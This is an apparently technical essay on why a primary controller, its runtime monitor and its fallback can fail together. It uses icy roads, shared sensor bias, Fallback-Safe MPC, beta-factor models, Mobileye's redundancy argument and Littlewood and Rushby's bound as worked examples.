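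A shared gap in training data is dangerous even though a network isn't always wrong in that gap, and networks with different tasks may go wrong in different ways. Suppose that 1% of journeys are icy, and that the policy, the critic and the recovery policy each fail on half of the icy journeys, independently of one another, and never fail elsewhere. A crash requires the policy to fail and either the critic to miss the danger or the recovery policy to respond badly. This happens on 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of icy journeys, which is 375 crashes in 100,000 journeys. An engineer who knew only that each network fails on 0.5% of all journeys, and assumed these failures were independent, would expect about 5.

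Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues published in 2021, is an early example of this three-part design. Its safety critic learns the probability that the robot will break a safety rule in the future, with later violations counting for less:

risk(state, action) = 1 if the state breaks the rule, otherwise γ × expected risk(next state, next action)

where γ is slightly less than 1. The robot follows its task policy while the estimated risk of the proposed action stays below a threshold, and otherwise follows the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic and the recovery policy on a set of recorded violations, before the task policy starts to learn. This is a sensible answer to one kind of gap, since ordinary recordings of good driving contain few crashes. It covers only the kinds of violation that somebody recorded, although the networks continue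 to learn from what the robot then experiences.

The equation makes the critic's estimate for one state depend on its estimate for the next. If the next state lies outside the data, the error there spreads back to states that the data do cover. In one version of Recovery RL, the recovery policy is trained to choose the actions that the critic rates as least risky, so the monitor and the fallback both depend on the critic. If the critic wrongly rates hard steering on ice as safe, the monitor allows that action and the recovery policy learns to prefer it. Another version plans its recovery with a model of the plant learned from the same recordings, and it still uses the critic's ratings to compare plans.

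In latent-space safety filters, the sharing is concentrated in one component, the learned world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter, designed to prevent failures that are hard to write as equations, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. The filter's world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state.

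A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The filter then learns a value V(z) that, apart from a discount factor used in training, satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) }

where f is the world model's prediction. V(z) is the worst margin that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The latent states with a positive V therefore form a recovery region. The monitor intervenes when V falls close to zero, and the fallback takes the action that keeps V highest.

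Both the monitor's threshold test and the fallback's action therefore depend on f and ℓ. If the recordings contain no bag that tears, the world model may predict that a hard pull leaves the bag intact. The monitor then accepts the pull, and the fallback may choose it as the safest action. Calculating V more accurately would not help, because the mistake is in the prediction.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed this problem later in 2025, in *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They measure how much several learned predictors disagree about the next latent state, and use data to set a threshold above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. The filter treats unfamiliar states as failures when it calculates V, so it steers the robot away before it reaches them. They tested the filter in simulation and on a robot arm.

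This remedy changes the default in the missing region from "probably safe" to "keep out", which is an improvement when the monitor and the fallback share a model. It works as long as the predictors disagree where they are wrong, but predictors trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, as the classifiers of Gottschalk and colleagues did on the images they classified most confidently.

The robot must also be able to stay out of the unfamiliar region. An arm can avoid pulling a bag harder than it has before, but a car can end up in the unfamiliar region without taking any unusual action if the road freezes during the journey. The car's filter may correctly flag the state as unfamiliar, but the fallback must still choose how to brake and steer, using a world model that has never had data from ice.

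## When the switching monitor relies on the same assumption

In that example, the filter at least recognises the icy road as unfamiliar. A monitor that shares the primary's false assumption may never raise an alarm, in which case even a sound fallback won't run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit a command and the assumptions behind the fallback.

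The monitor can fail to trigger, or trigger only after the state has left the recovery region. It can also trigger correctly and in time, but on evidence about the primary alone, which doesn't show whether the fallback's assumptions (A_F) still hold. Suppose 1,000 missions need the fallback. If the monitor fails to trigger in 100 and triggers too late in another 100, and A_F is false in 8% of the remaining 800, the fallback saves 736. A perfect fallback would save 64 more missions, while a perfect monitor would save 184 more.

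### Errors that a comparison cannot detect

Many monitors compare two sensors and trigger when the readings differ. Suppose both sensors measure the position p, here the distance to the stopped truck, and both have the same error b:

y₁ = p + b

y₂ = p + b

The difference y₁ − y₂ is zero whatever b is, so the monitor stays silent. Cleverer software would not help, because the pairs (p, b) and (p + d, b − d) give identical readings for every d:

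(p + d) + (b − d) = p + b

If both sensors read 26 metres, the truck may be 26 metres away, or it may be 22 metres away with both readings 4 metres too long. Watching for longer doesn't help if the error b is constant, because the readings then change by exactly as much as the true distance. Similarly, the two frozen sensors on flight 888T agreed closely enough to pass a comparison.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, defines a realistic test, called "weak-OR", that detects a fault when some of the compared components have failed but may pass when all of them have. Its example is two image classifiers that learned from similar data and give the same wrong label.

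A third sensor of the same type would add another copy of p + b. A sensor that works on a different physical principle has its own error c, so it reads y₃ = p + c, and the comparison becomes

y₁ − y₃ = b − c

If c is at most 1 metre in either direction, a difference of 4 metres means that b is between 3 and 5 metres, and the monitor can trigger. But the bound on c is an assumption too. Without it, the first two sensors could be right and the third 4 metres too short. A majority vote can pick the wrong value here, as it did on the A321. The car can avoid the choice by acting on the shortest distance, since braking early is usually safe. An aircraft with two estimates of its angle of attack can't do the same, because an error in either direction can be dangerous.

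Engineers face the same problem with faults in the plant. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) examines the cylinders that turn a turbine's blades. The standard sensors cannot distinguish extra friction in a cylinder from a change in the outside force on it. Adding a force sensor would make the friction detectable, but engineers could not distinguish it from a fault in the new sensor.

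### Wheels that lock on ice

A car's four wheel-speed sensors all measure wheel rotation, which gives the car's speed only if the tyres roll without slipping, so their redundancy doesn't help when all four wheels slip. If the fallback brakes hard on ice and the wheels lock, all four sensors read zero while the car is still sliding at almost 20 metres per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car takes about ten seconds and 102 metres to stop.

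A monitor that relies on these sensors calculates a stopping distance of zero, so it classifies the car as inside the recovery region at any distance from the truck. If it is designed to return control to the network once the car has stopped, it will do so while the car is still sliding.

Anti-lock brakes prevent locking by limiting the slip of each wheel:

slip = (vehicle speed − wheel speed) / vehicle speed

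The monitor needs a vehicle speed that does not come from the wheels alone. According to *IMU Based Velocity Estimation Impact on Stopping Distance* (2023), a study of heavy trucks, wheel-speed sensors become inaccurate as soon as the driver brakes, because the tyres start to slip. The study adds an inertial unit, which measures acceleration. Adding up its readings over time gives a speed that does not depend on grip, but the errors add up too. On a 5% slope, an uncorrected accelerometer registers about 0.5 metres per second squared of gravity, which becomes an error of 5 metres per second after ten seconds. The resulting speed estimate is poor for navigation but accurate enough to distinguish a stopped car from one that has just begun to slide at 20 metres per second.

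A monitor can also test whether the readings are physically possible. If the wheels go from 20 metres per second to zero in 0.2 seconds, that is a deceleration of 100 metres per second squared, and tyres on a dry road can reach only about 8. But that limit again assumes dry-road friction. If the wheels slow at 8 metres per second squared on ice, they stop after 2.5 seconds and pass the test, while the car is still moving at about 15 metres per second. The monitor would need the true friction value to set a tighter limit, and *Experimental Test of Vehicle Longitudinal Velocity and Road Frictim Estimation* (2009) points out that cars have no sensor for it.

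### Residual tests and slow changes

Instead of comparing sensors with one another, a monitor can compare a measurement with a model's prediction. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) defines the residual as

r = measurement − prediction

Ideally, the residual is zero when nothing is wrong. Noise and small model errors make it fluctuate, so engineers use a statistical test or a threshold to decide when it has changed significantly.

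An adaptive estimator can keep the residual small while the plant changes. Suppose a car estimates how fast full braking would slow it, and updates this estimate every time it brakes, using the same kind of formula as the distance estimator. It uses the old estimate as its prediction, then adds K × r to it, where r is the residual. If the brakes weaken by c with each use, the residual grows until each correction matches the change, then stays at a size of c/K. With K = 0.2 and brakes that weaken from 8 to 4 metres per second squared over 200 uses, c is 0.02 and the residual settles at 0.1. It would never reach a threshold of 0.5, although the stopping distance has doubled from 25 to 50 metres. If the brakes had lost the same strength overnight, the first residual would have been 4.

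Adaptation is harmless if the monitor calculates the stopping distance from the new estimate. It is dangerous if the designers computed the recovery region in advance for a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. A simple remedy is to test the estimate as well as the residual, as RSimplex does with its estimate of what the model leaves out. If the fallback's proof requires at least 7 metres per second squared, the estimate reaches that limit after about 54 uses.

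*When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova et al., 2026) describes the same effect in flying robots. The robots' estimators combine a camera, lidar or radar with an inertial unit, and estimate the inertial unit's constant errors, or biases, along with the robot's motion. When something unexpected happens, the estimator may account for it by adjusting the bias estimates, so the paper calls the biases a "dumping ground". The residuals then stay small and the reported uncertainty looks plausible, even though the estimated position is wrong. The researchers provoked this in a camera-based estimator with fast movements and blank surfaces, and the true position fell outside the range that the estimator reported as nearly certain to contain it.

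Lanegger and colleagues propose watching for rapid fluctuations in the estimated speed, which increase when the sensors conflict. On 23 minutes of flight data, this method detected 51% to 58% of the labelled failures, and 60% to 84% of its alarms were correct. These figures depend partly on agreement between estimators, because the researchers usually labelled an estimator as faulty when it differed from two others that agreed. An error common to two estimators could therefore go unlabelled unless the drift was clear enough to mark by hand.

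Some lasting faults appear in the residual only briefly. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) distinguishes between faults that keep the residual away from zero and faults whose effect on it fades while the fault persists. Suppose a monitor checks whether the measured distance changes as expected from the car's movement. A sensor that suddenly starts reading 4 metres too far causes one large residual and then passes every later check. If the monitor returns control as soon as the alarm clears, the sensor will still be reading 4 metres too far.

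### Why passing a test does not confirm the model

Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a test called model invalidation. A model, together with bounds on noise and uncertain parameters, allows a set of input and output records. If the observed record is outside this set, the model or at least one of its bounds is wrong. If the record is inside the set, it is compatible with the model but may also be compatible with a faulty plant. Harirchi and Ozay note that nobody can detect a fault whose records are identical to those of the normal system.

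A fault is called T-detectable if no record of T steps fits both the normal model and the fault model, so T is an upper limit on the detection delay. If a car brakes gently, ice is not T-detectable for any T, because the car can decelerate at 1 metre per second squared on both ice and dry asphalt. Once the network commands 4 metres per second squared and the car achieves only 2, the record no longer fits the dry-road model. This does not prove that the road is icy, since worn brakes could produce the same record.

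A test during normal driving therefore gives little evidence about full braking, which is what the fallback will do. Engineers can choose commands that expose a hidden fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) does this for perception by predicting what the system would output under each possible fault and using control commands to make the faults easier to distinguish. Braking briefly and firmly would similarly test road grip, but only on the stretch of road under the tyres.

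Statistical guarantees can also be one-sided. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a mathematical function that should decrease on average if a controller's safety proof applies. The monitor guarantees a limit on false alarms over the whole run, but its accuracy in detecting real violations is an empirical claim. An alarm is therefore stronger evidence of a violation than silence is evidence that there was none.

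The two controllers rely on different assumptions, so each assumption needs its own tests. The tests of the fallback's assumption, A_F, have to run while the primary is still in control.

| Evidence against A_P | Evidence against A_F | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The primary continues |
| Yes | No | The fallback takes over |
| No | Yes | The primary slows down or stops while it still works |
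| Yes | Yes | The system needs another fallback or a last resort |

A monitor that tests only A_P cannot distinguish the first row from the third. In the third, the network drives well, but the brakes needed to rescue the car have lost half their strength. Checking whether camera images look familiar would not reveal this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which examines aircraft that land by camera, acknowledges that some failures come from faults not visible in the input data.

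Testing every assumption would also cause many needless handovers. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) recommends splitting a proof's assumptions into parts that available sensors can check, and choosing assumptions whose failure usually means real danger.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) design the primary controller, the fallback and the monitor together for vehicles that depend on a neural network for perception. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead with a model of the plant, carries out the first step and plans again.

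The designers first set a bound on the perception error in normal conditions. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, this bound was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. A larger bound forces the primary controller to drive more cautiously, while a smaller one makes the fallback trigger more often.

In every cycle, the controller calculates two plans. The first is for carrying out the task and uses the network's estimates. The second must lead to a state that is safe without the network, such as a standstill, and may use only a separate fallback measurement, such as the aircraft's speed. This second plan must work for every perception error within the bound and every disturbance the designers allowed for.

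Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor triggers one cycle later, the aircraft has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the second. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within its limits if the perception error remains within the bound until the monitor triggers.

That condition puts the burden on the monitor, which receives an anomaly score for each image. Sinha and colleagues calibrate it with recorded runs in which they know the true position. From each run where perception fails, they take the score at the first moment when the error exceeds the bound. The monitor then triggers if the current score is higher than enough of these recorded scores. The probability that it misses a perception failure is at most

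δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is a setting that the designers choose, n is the number of recorded failures, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones. With 50 recorded failures, δ = 0.08 and TV = 0, the limit is about 10%, and the monitor triggers when the current score exceeds at least five of the 50. For a limit of 1%, the designers need at least 100 recorded failures, or the monitor has to trigger all the time.

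Sinha and colleagues first simulated a small drone whose vision could fail. When vision failed during a landing, their controller flew the drone away, while a controller that assumed reliable vision crashed it. On another flight, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. With their controller, it kept a landing place within reach on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that reached the far side. When a different controller looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone landed on the road. Both trials used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

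Sinha and colleagues ran the taxiing trials in a flight simulator. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its errors grew immediately when rain began during a run. After calibrating the monitor on 100 runs, they tested it on 900 new ones. The share of missed failures stayed below the calculated limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway.

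These are good results for weather like that in the calibration runs. For a new kind of weather, TV may be large, and Sinha and colleagues say they cannot bound it tightly without further assumptions.

The design also assumes that the fallback measurement is always accurate. The aircraft's speed sensors were always right in the simulator, so the trials did not test this assumption. On a real runway, the snow that confuses the camera could also lock the wheels and lengthen the stop. The anomaly score measures how poorly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and it contains no information about the speed sensors or the brakes. The monitor could therefore switch at the right moment to a fallback whose assumptions the snow had already violated.

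### Measured miss rates and delays

Like a delay in braking, a delay in detection uses up distance, so designers have to shrink the recovery region to allow for it. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) shows that identifying a fault can take longer than detecting it, and gives a separate limit for each delay. The longer limit applies if the monitor has to choose between several fallbacks.

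Published miss rates often ignore this deadline. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the monitor gives a warning at any time during the failed run, and reports detection time separately. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports detecting 91% of failures by requiring two indicators to agree, one based on the robot's observations and one on its planned actions. A more sensitive version predicted every failure but very often gave false alarms. Neither detection rate measures how many warnings came early enough for a fallback to help.

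For robots that turn images and instructions into movements, *RESCUE* (2026) compares the time of each monitor's alarm with the last moment at which an intervention could still save the run. In one test condition, every real monitor raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the runs where both times existed. The moment often came early in these runs, so a late alarm does not by itself prove that the monitor was slow. Even so, a fallback triggered by a late alarm would start too late to save the run.

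*RESCUE* also found that laboratory figures could be misleading. One monitor, set to give false alarms in 5% of runs, gave them in 26.5%. All 262 failed runs reached the time limit, so a monitor could identify them by their length. After a correction for length, one indicator's score for separating failures from successes fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A monitor can also estimate directly whether the fallback will succeed. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a humanoid robot's balancing controller could bring it back to a stable stance within three seconds. The monitor hands over to that controller when recovery looks doubtful or the state is unfamiliar. In simulation, it gave no false alarms during undisturbed walking and predicted every fall. Its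 confident predictions came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground.

Under the hardest pushes, the monitor reduced falls only from 12.2% to 8.9% of 4,096 runs. It helped much more when the fault was in the primary controller. When noise and sensor blackouts impaired the walking controller and there were no pushes, falls dropped from 35% to 10.6%. The balancing controller can still recover from poor walking if it takes over early enough, but a hard push can put the robot beyond recovery almost at once. Feng and colleagues suggest using the remaining half-second to start a different fallback that reduces the damage from the fall.

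The monitor learned from simulations with varied floor friction, body mass and motor settings. Feng and colleagues expect fewer falls on a real robot if its properties lie well within those ranges. On a floor more slippery than any in the simulations, the monitor could overestimate what the balancing controller can do and trigger too late. Checking whether the robot's posture is familiar would not reveal the problem, because the state the monitor receives does not include floor friction.

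## Arguing that two controllers will not fail together

A regulator who has to approve a driverless car will want to know how often both of its controllers fail on the same journey. Nobody can observe enough of these rare events before the car goes on sale, so engineers usually calculate the figure from two rates that they can measure. Suppose the network fails in 1 mission in 100 and the braking fallback in 1 in 1,000. The common argument has four steps:

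1. Tests have established both rates.
2. The two controllers fail independently.
3. The fallback's rate also applies in the conditions in which it has to take over.
4. Both controllers therefore fail in 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 mission in 100,000.

Failures of the monitor would come on top of this figure.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is the easiest to support. If a controller fails with probability p, the probability that it completes n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so 3,000 missions without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that p is at most 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. They require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was right.

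Testers also have to count the trials correctly. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) points out that images are not independent, even if a perception program processes each one separately. Three thousand images from one sunny drive therefore provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

The experiments with student programs and neural networks give engineers no reason to take the second premise for granted. They can do without it by using the exact rule:

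P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the primary has failed)

Engineers have to estimate the second factor from missions in which the primary failed. To show that it is at most 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 such missions without a fallback failure. The primary fails in 1 mission in 100, so collecting these takes about 300,000 missions, the same number as a direct test of the joint rate.

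Engineers can produce handovers faster by deliberately inserting errors into the primary, as Jäger and colleagues did with their robot. This tests whether the fallback can rescue the plant from a bad controller. It does not test the third premise, because inserting an error does not change the operating conditions, such as whether the road is wet or dry.

The same gap can appear in other arguments that multiply rates. *Self-driving car safety quantification* describes how a team could argue for less than one collision in 100,000 kilometres by showing that the car meets less than one stationary object per 100 kilometres and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Both figures could be right, but their product could still underestimate the collision rate if stopped vehicles are more common in fog, where detection is also worse.

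### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often correct for dependence with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects both channels at once and that the rest are independent. A typical application is standby equipment, such as two emergency valves, whose faults stay hidden until the next periodic test.

Let λ be the failure rate of one channel and τ the time between tests. At time t after a test, one channel has failed with probability of about λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval. If the channels are independent, both have failed with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. With shared causes, the average becomes

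P(both failed) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

For λτ = 0.01 and β = 5%, the independent term is about 0.00003 and the common term 0.00025. Shared causes therefore produce about 90% of the joint failures, although they produce only 5% of each channel's failures. The second channel reduces the probability of failure from 0.005 to 0.00028, a factor of 18, while fully independent channels would have given a factor of 150. More reliable valves would raise the factor of 18 only slightly, because in this model a second channel can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here.

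This model fits a false assumption badly. It includes the factor τ because a mechanic repairs a broken valve after a test reveals it. A brake test in a dry garage reveals no fault the day before or the day after a frost, and the ice stays on the road as long as the weather is cold.

Two different controllers also don't have a single β. In the earlier example, the primary's assumption was false in 1,000 of 100,000 missions, the fallback's in 100, and both in 80. Those 80 shared failures are 8% of the primary's failures and 80% of the fallback's. Retraining that removed failures only the primary has would raise the 8%, and moving the car from Arizona to Norway could change both percentages. Engineers usually take β from records of similar equipment, and a new neural network has no such records.

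It makes more sense to estimate the common term directly, as the frequency of particular events. If heavy snow affects 200 of 100,000 missions and makes both assumptions false in 40% of them, it accounts for 80 joint failures. An engineer can check the frequency of heavy snow against weather records and the 40% figure with tests in snow. The total will still leave out any event nobody has thought of.

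### Common causes in four driving architectures

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) splits failures in a similar way. It compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision.

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving channels; voters pass on an output if a majority agrees |
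| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | A primary, a fallback and one monitor that checks both |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | A primary and a fallback, each with its own monitor |
| AD-EYE | A primary, a monitor that checks it, and a fallback that no monitor checks |

In all four, the car carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, if no channel can supply an acceptable command. The model simulates component failures at random times and calculates whether each combination leaves the car driving, stops it safely or puts it in danger.

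Drago and colleagues assumed a failure rate of one per 100,000 hours for complex components, such as the driving channels and monitors, and one per million hours for simple ones, such as voters. In the standard case, 12.5% of the complex components' failures had a common cause. They assumed that a failed component produces wrong output in 30% of cases and no output in the rest, and that the stored manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time. For triple redundancy, they also varied how often healthy channels produce different outputs.

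The ranking depended on the measure. Over 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design was the most likely to avoid a dangerous outcome. Triple redundancy kept the car driving longest, unless its healthy channels often disagreed, in which case it came last. In the very long run, when every car has stopped, safely or not, AD-EYE ended safely most often, followed by the channel-wise design. A design that keeps the car driving after one failure gives a second failure more time to occur.

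Drago and colleagues then varied the share of failures that were independent, from a low of 80% or 85% (the paper gives both figures) to 95%. The split between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed. Much of this result follows from how the model is built, so it is weak evidence that common causes matter little.

Take a design with three complex components. According to the paper, independent failures occur at a rate proportional to pλ and common-cause failures at a rate proportional to (1 − p)λ, where p is the independent share. If each component has its own independent rate and one common-cause event can strike several of them, the first failure has a common cause with probability

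(1 − p) / (1 + 2p)

This is 7.7% for p = 0.80 and 1.7% for p = 0.95, so the kind of first failure changes in only 6% of cases across the whole range. The channel-wise and AD-EYE designs try to stop the car after the first failure. Their share of unsafe endings can therefore change by at most about 6 percentage points, and only if every common-cause failure ended badly and every independent one ended well. The formula also explains why the modelled cars last longer when more of the failures are shared. One common event replaces several separate ones, so the first failure comes later.

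The model also gives the stored manoeuvre the same chance of success whatever caused the other failures. But ice that made the primary, the monitor and the fallback fail would also lengthen the emergency stop, so the model represents a software fault in several components better than it represents an icy road. This could matter a great deal, because the outcomes for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design changed clearly when Drago and colleagues varied the manoeuvre's success rate between 75% and 95%. They acknowledge that they have not validated the model against real systems, and they offer it for comparing designs.

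### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that its two sensing systems are independent because their sensors work on different physical principles. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems in its production design. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the usual practice of merging data from all the sensors into one model of the surroundings, in which each sensor supplies what the others lack. In Mobileye's design, each system has to detect everything and build a complete model, so the car can continue safely if one fails.

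*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also argues that merged sensors are not independent if the system needs all of them for an accurate model, even if they cover the same area. With two independent channels, both would have to fail at exactly the same time for the system to fail.

Separate channels would also need much less test data. Mobileye argues that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities, so each channel can be tested against a much less demanding target. The company estimates that a merged system needs hundreds of millions of hours of data after every software update, while each separate channel needs only tens of thousands. (Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* gives a figure of millions for a merged system.) Tens of thousands of hours per channel is consistent with a target of one critical error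 in a billion hours, since the square root of a billion is about 32,000.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do not require complete independence. They call two errors one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first occurs) × P(second occurs)

The condition is one-sided because channels that fail together less often than independent ones cause no problem. Full independence satisfies it with c = 1, while the two controllers with 80 joint failures in 100,000 missions need c = 80. For a joint rate of one error in a billion hours, the requirement on each channel grows only with the square root of c:

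| c | Hours per error that each channel must achieve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 80 | 280,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 million |

Two channels can therefore be far from independent and still need much less testing than a single channel. This is a strength of Mobileye's argument, provided that c is known.

There are good reasons to expect c to be fairly small. Darkness blinds a camera but not a radar or a lidar. A camera may miss a white truck against a bright sky, but the truck still reflects radio waves. Mobileye also uses different algorithms within each channel, for example recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation from several cameras. However, heavy snow or dust can impair cameras and lidar together, so that the system has to rely on radar alone. Errors that begin at different times can also overlap. If snow disables one channel for an hour, any error in the other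 during that hour is enough for both to fail together.

Even two perfect channels would cover only perception. Both feed the same program, which decides how to drive, and in the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a safe following distance depends on an assumed minimum for how hard the car can brake. If that value is wrong for an icy road, accurate distances from both channels won't correct it. Mobileye treats driving decisions as a separate problem, with its own safety argument. A later article, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), adds that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that developers must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

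### Why tests cannot confirm independence at very low rates

To find c, engineers have to know how often both channels fail together, which is what they were trying to calculate. Butler and Finelli (1991) explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* why engineers cannot measure this number by testing for systems that must fail less than once in 10 million hours.

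Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers might take that result as proof of independence and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

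Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly change the calculated probability of system failure. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and each fail in one run in a million, with a vote to decide the output. If the programs are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 for the same individual failure rates.

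Experiments can therefore refute independence but cannot confirm it at these rates. Knight and Leveson could refute it because their programs failed often enough to produce joint failures in a million runs. A model that allows for dependence has the same problem, since someone has to measure how strong the dependence is.

Butler and Finelli accept the assumption that random hardware faults are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. The laws of physics support this assumption, though tests cannot prove it. Butler and Finelli see no such support for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Physics supports part of Mobileye's claim, because it explains why darkness affects only one channel, but people designed the software that interprets each sensor's signals.

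With Mobileye's figures, this argument implies that testing the channels separately saves much less data than promised. Suppose each channel has one error in 32,000 hours. To show that c is at most 10, engineers must show that joint errors occur less than once in 100 million hours. That takes about 300 million hours of data without a joint error, an amount that separate testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

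Large fleets can accumulate this many hours more easily than was possible in 1991. A million cars driving an hour a day reach 300 million hours in about ten months, and Mobileye can already use data from billions of miles driven by its customers. But a fleet that carries both channels provides this evidence only after the cars are on the road, and an update may make the old evidence less relevant. Joint errors are also hard to find in the data, because comparing the channels cannot reveal an object that both missed. Finding those errors requires a third source, such as human labels or crash reports.

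### A fallback that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of dependence by asking whether the second channel is perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might claim it has no design faults.

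Let p_A be the probability that the first channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the second is imperfect. Both can fail only if the first fails and the second is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

This multiplication is valid because whether a finished channel is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. If engineers know p_A, learning that the second channel is imperfect doesn't help them predict whether the first will fail on the next demand. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first does, so it already covers difficult demands that defeat both. With p_A = 1/1,000 and p_B = 1/100, the probability that both channels fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

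The result requires that each channel be able to make the system safe by itself and that very little machinery connect the two. The second channel must also be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. A single fault found during its final assessment invalidates that claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor who sees the first channel fail may begin to suspect the requirements that both channels share, and so lose confidence in the second as well. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such a shared flaw and assume that the system always fails if the flaw exists:

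P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates when no shared flaw exists. With C = 1/100,000, the result in the example doubles to about 2 in 100,000. Reducing P_A and P_B to 1 in 10,000 each would lower their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no figure lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

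An argument that two controllers will not fail together has to cover the assumptions they share, as an incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one selected as healthier had issued the right pumping commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to one mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

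For a primary controller with a monitor, they replace C with the rate of failures in shared mechanisms, such as sensors. They expect good design to make this rate small. The frozen sensors on the A320 and A321 show that designers can't take that for granted.

### Whether "perfect" covers a false assumption

By Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a braking fallback that cannot stop the car on ice is imperfect if the car will ever drive on ice. Its probability of imperfection, p_B, is then 1, so the bound is just the primary's failure probability, even if the fallback would stop the car safely on every dry road.

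The bound does not hold under a narrower definition of perfection, in which the fallback is perfect if its program does what the proof promises whenever the fallback's assumption, A_F, is true. A program can meet this definition and still fail when A_F is false, as on an icy road. Similarly, Littlewood and Rushby reject "has a valid proof of correctness" as a substitute for perfection because the specification behind the proof may be wrong.

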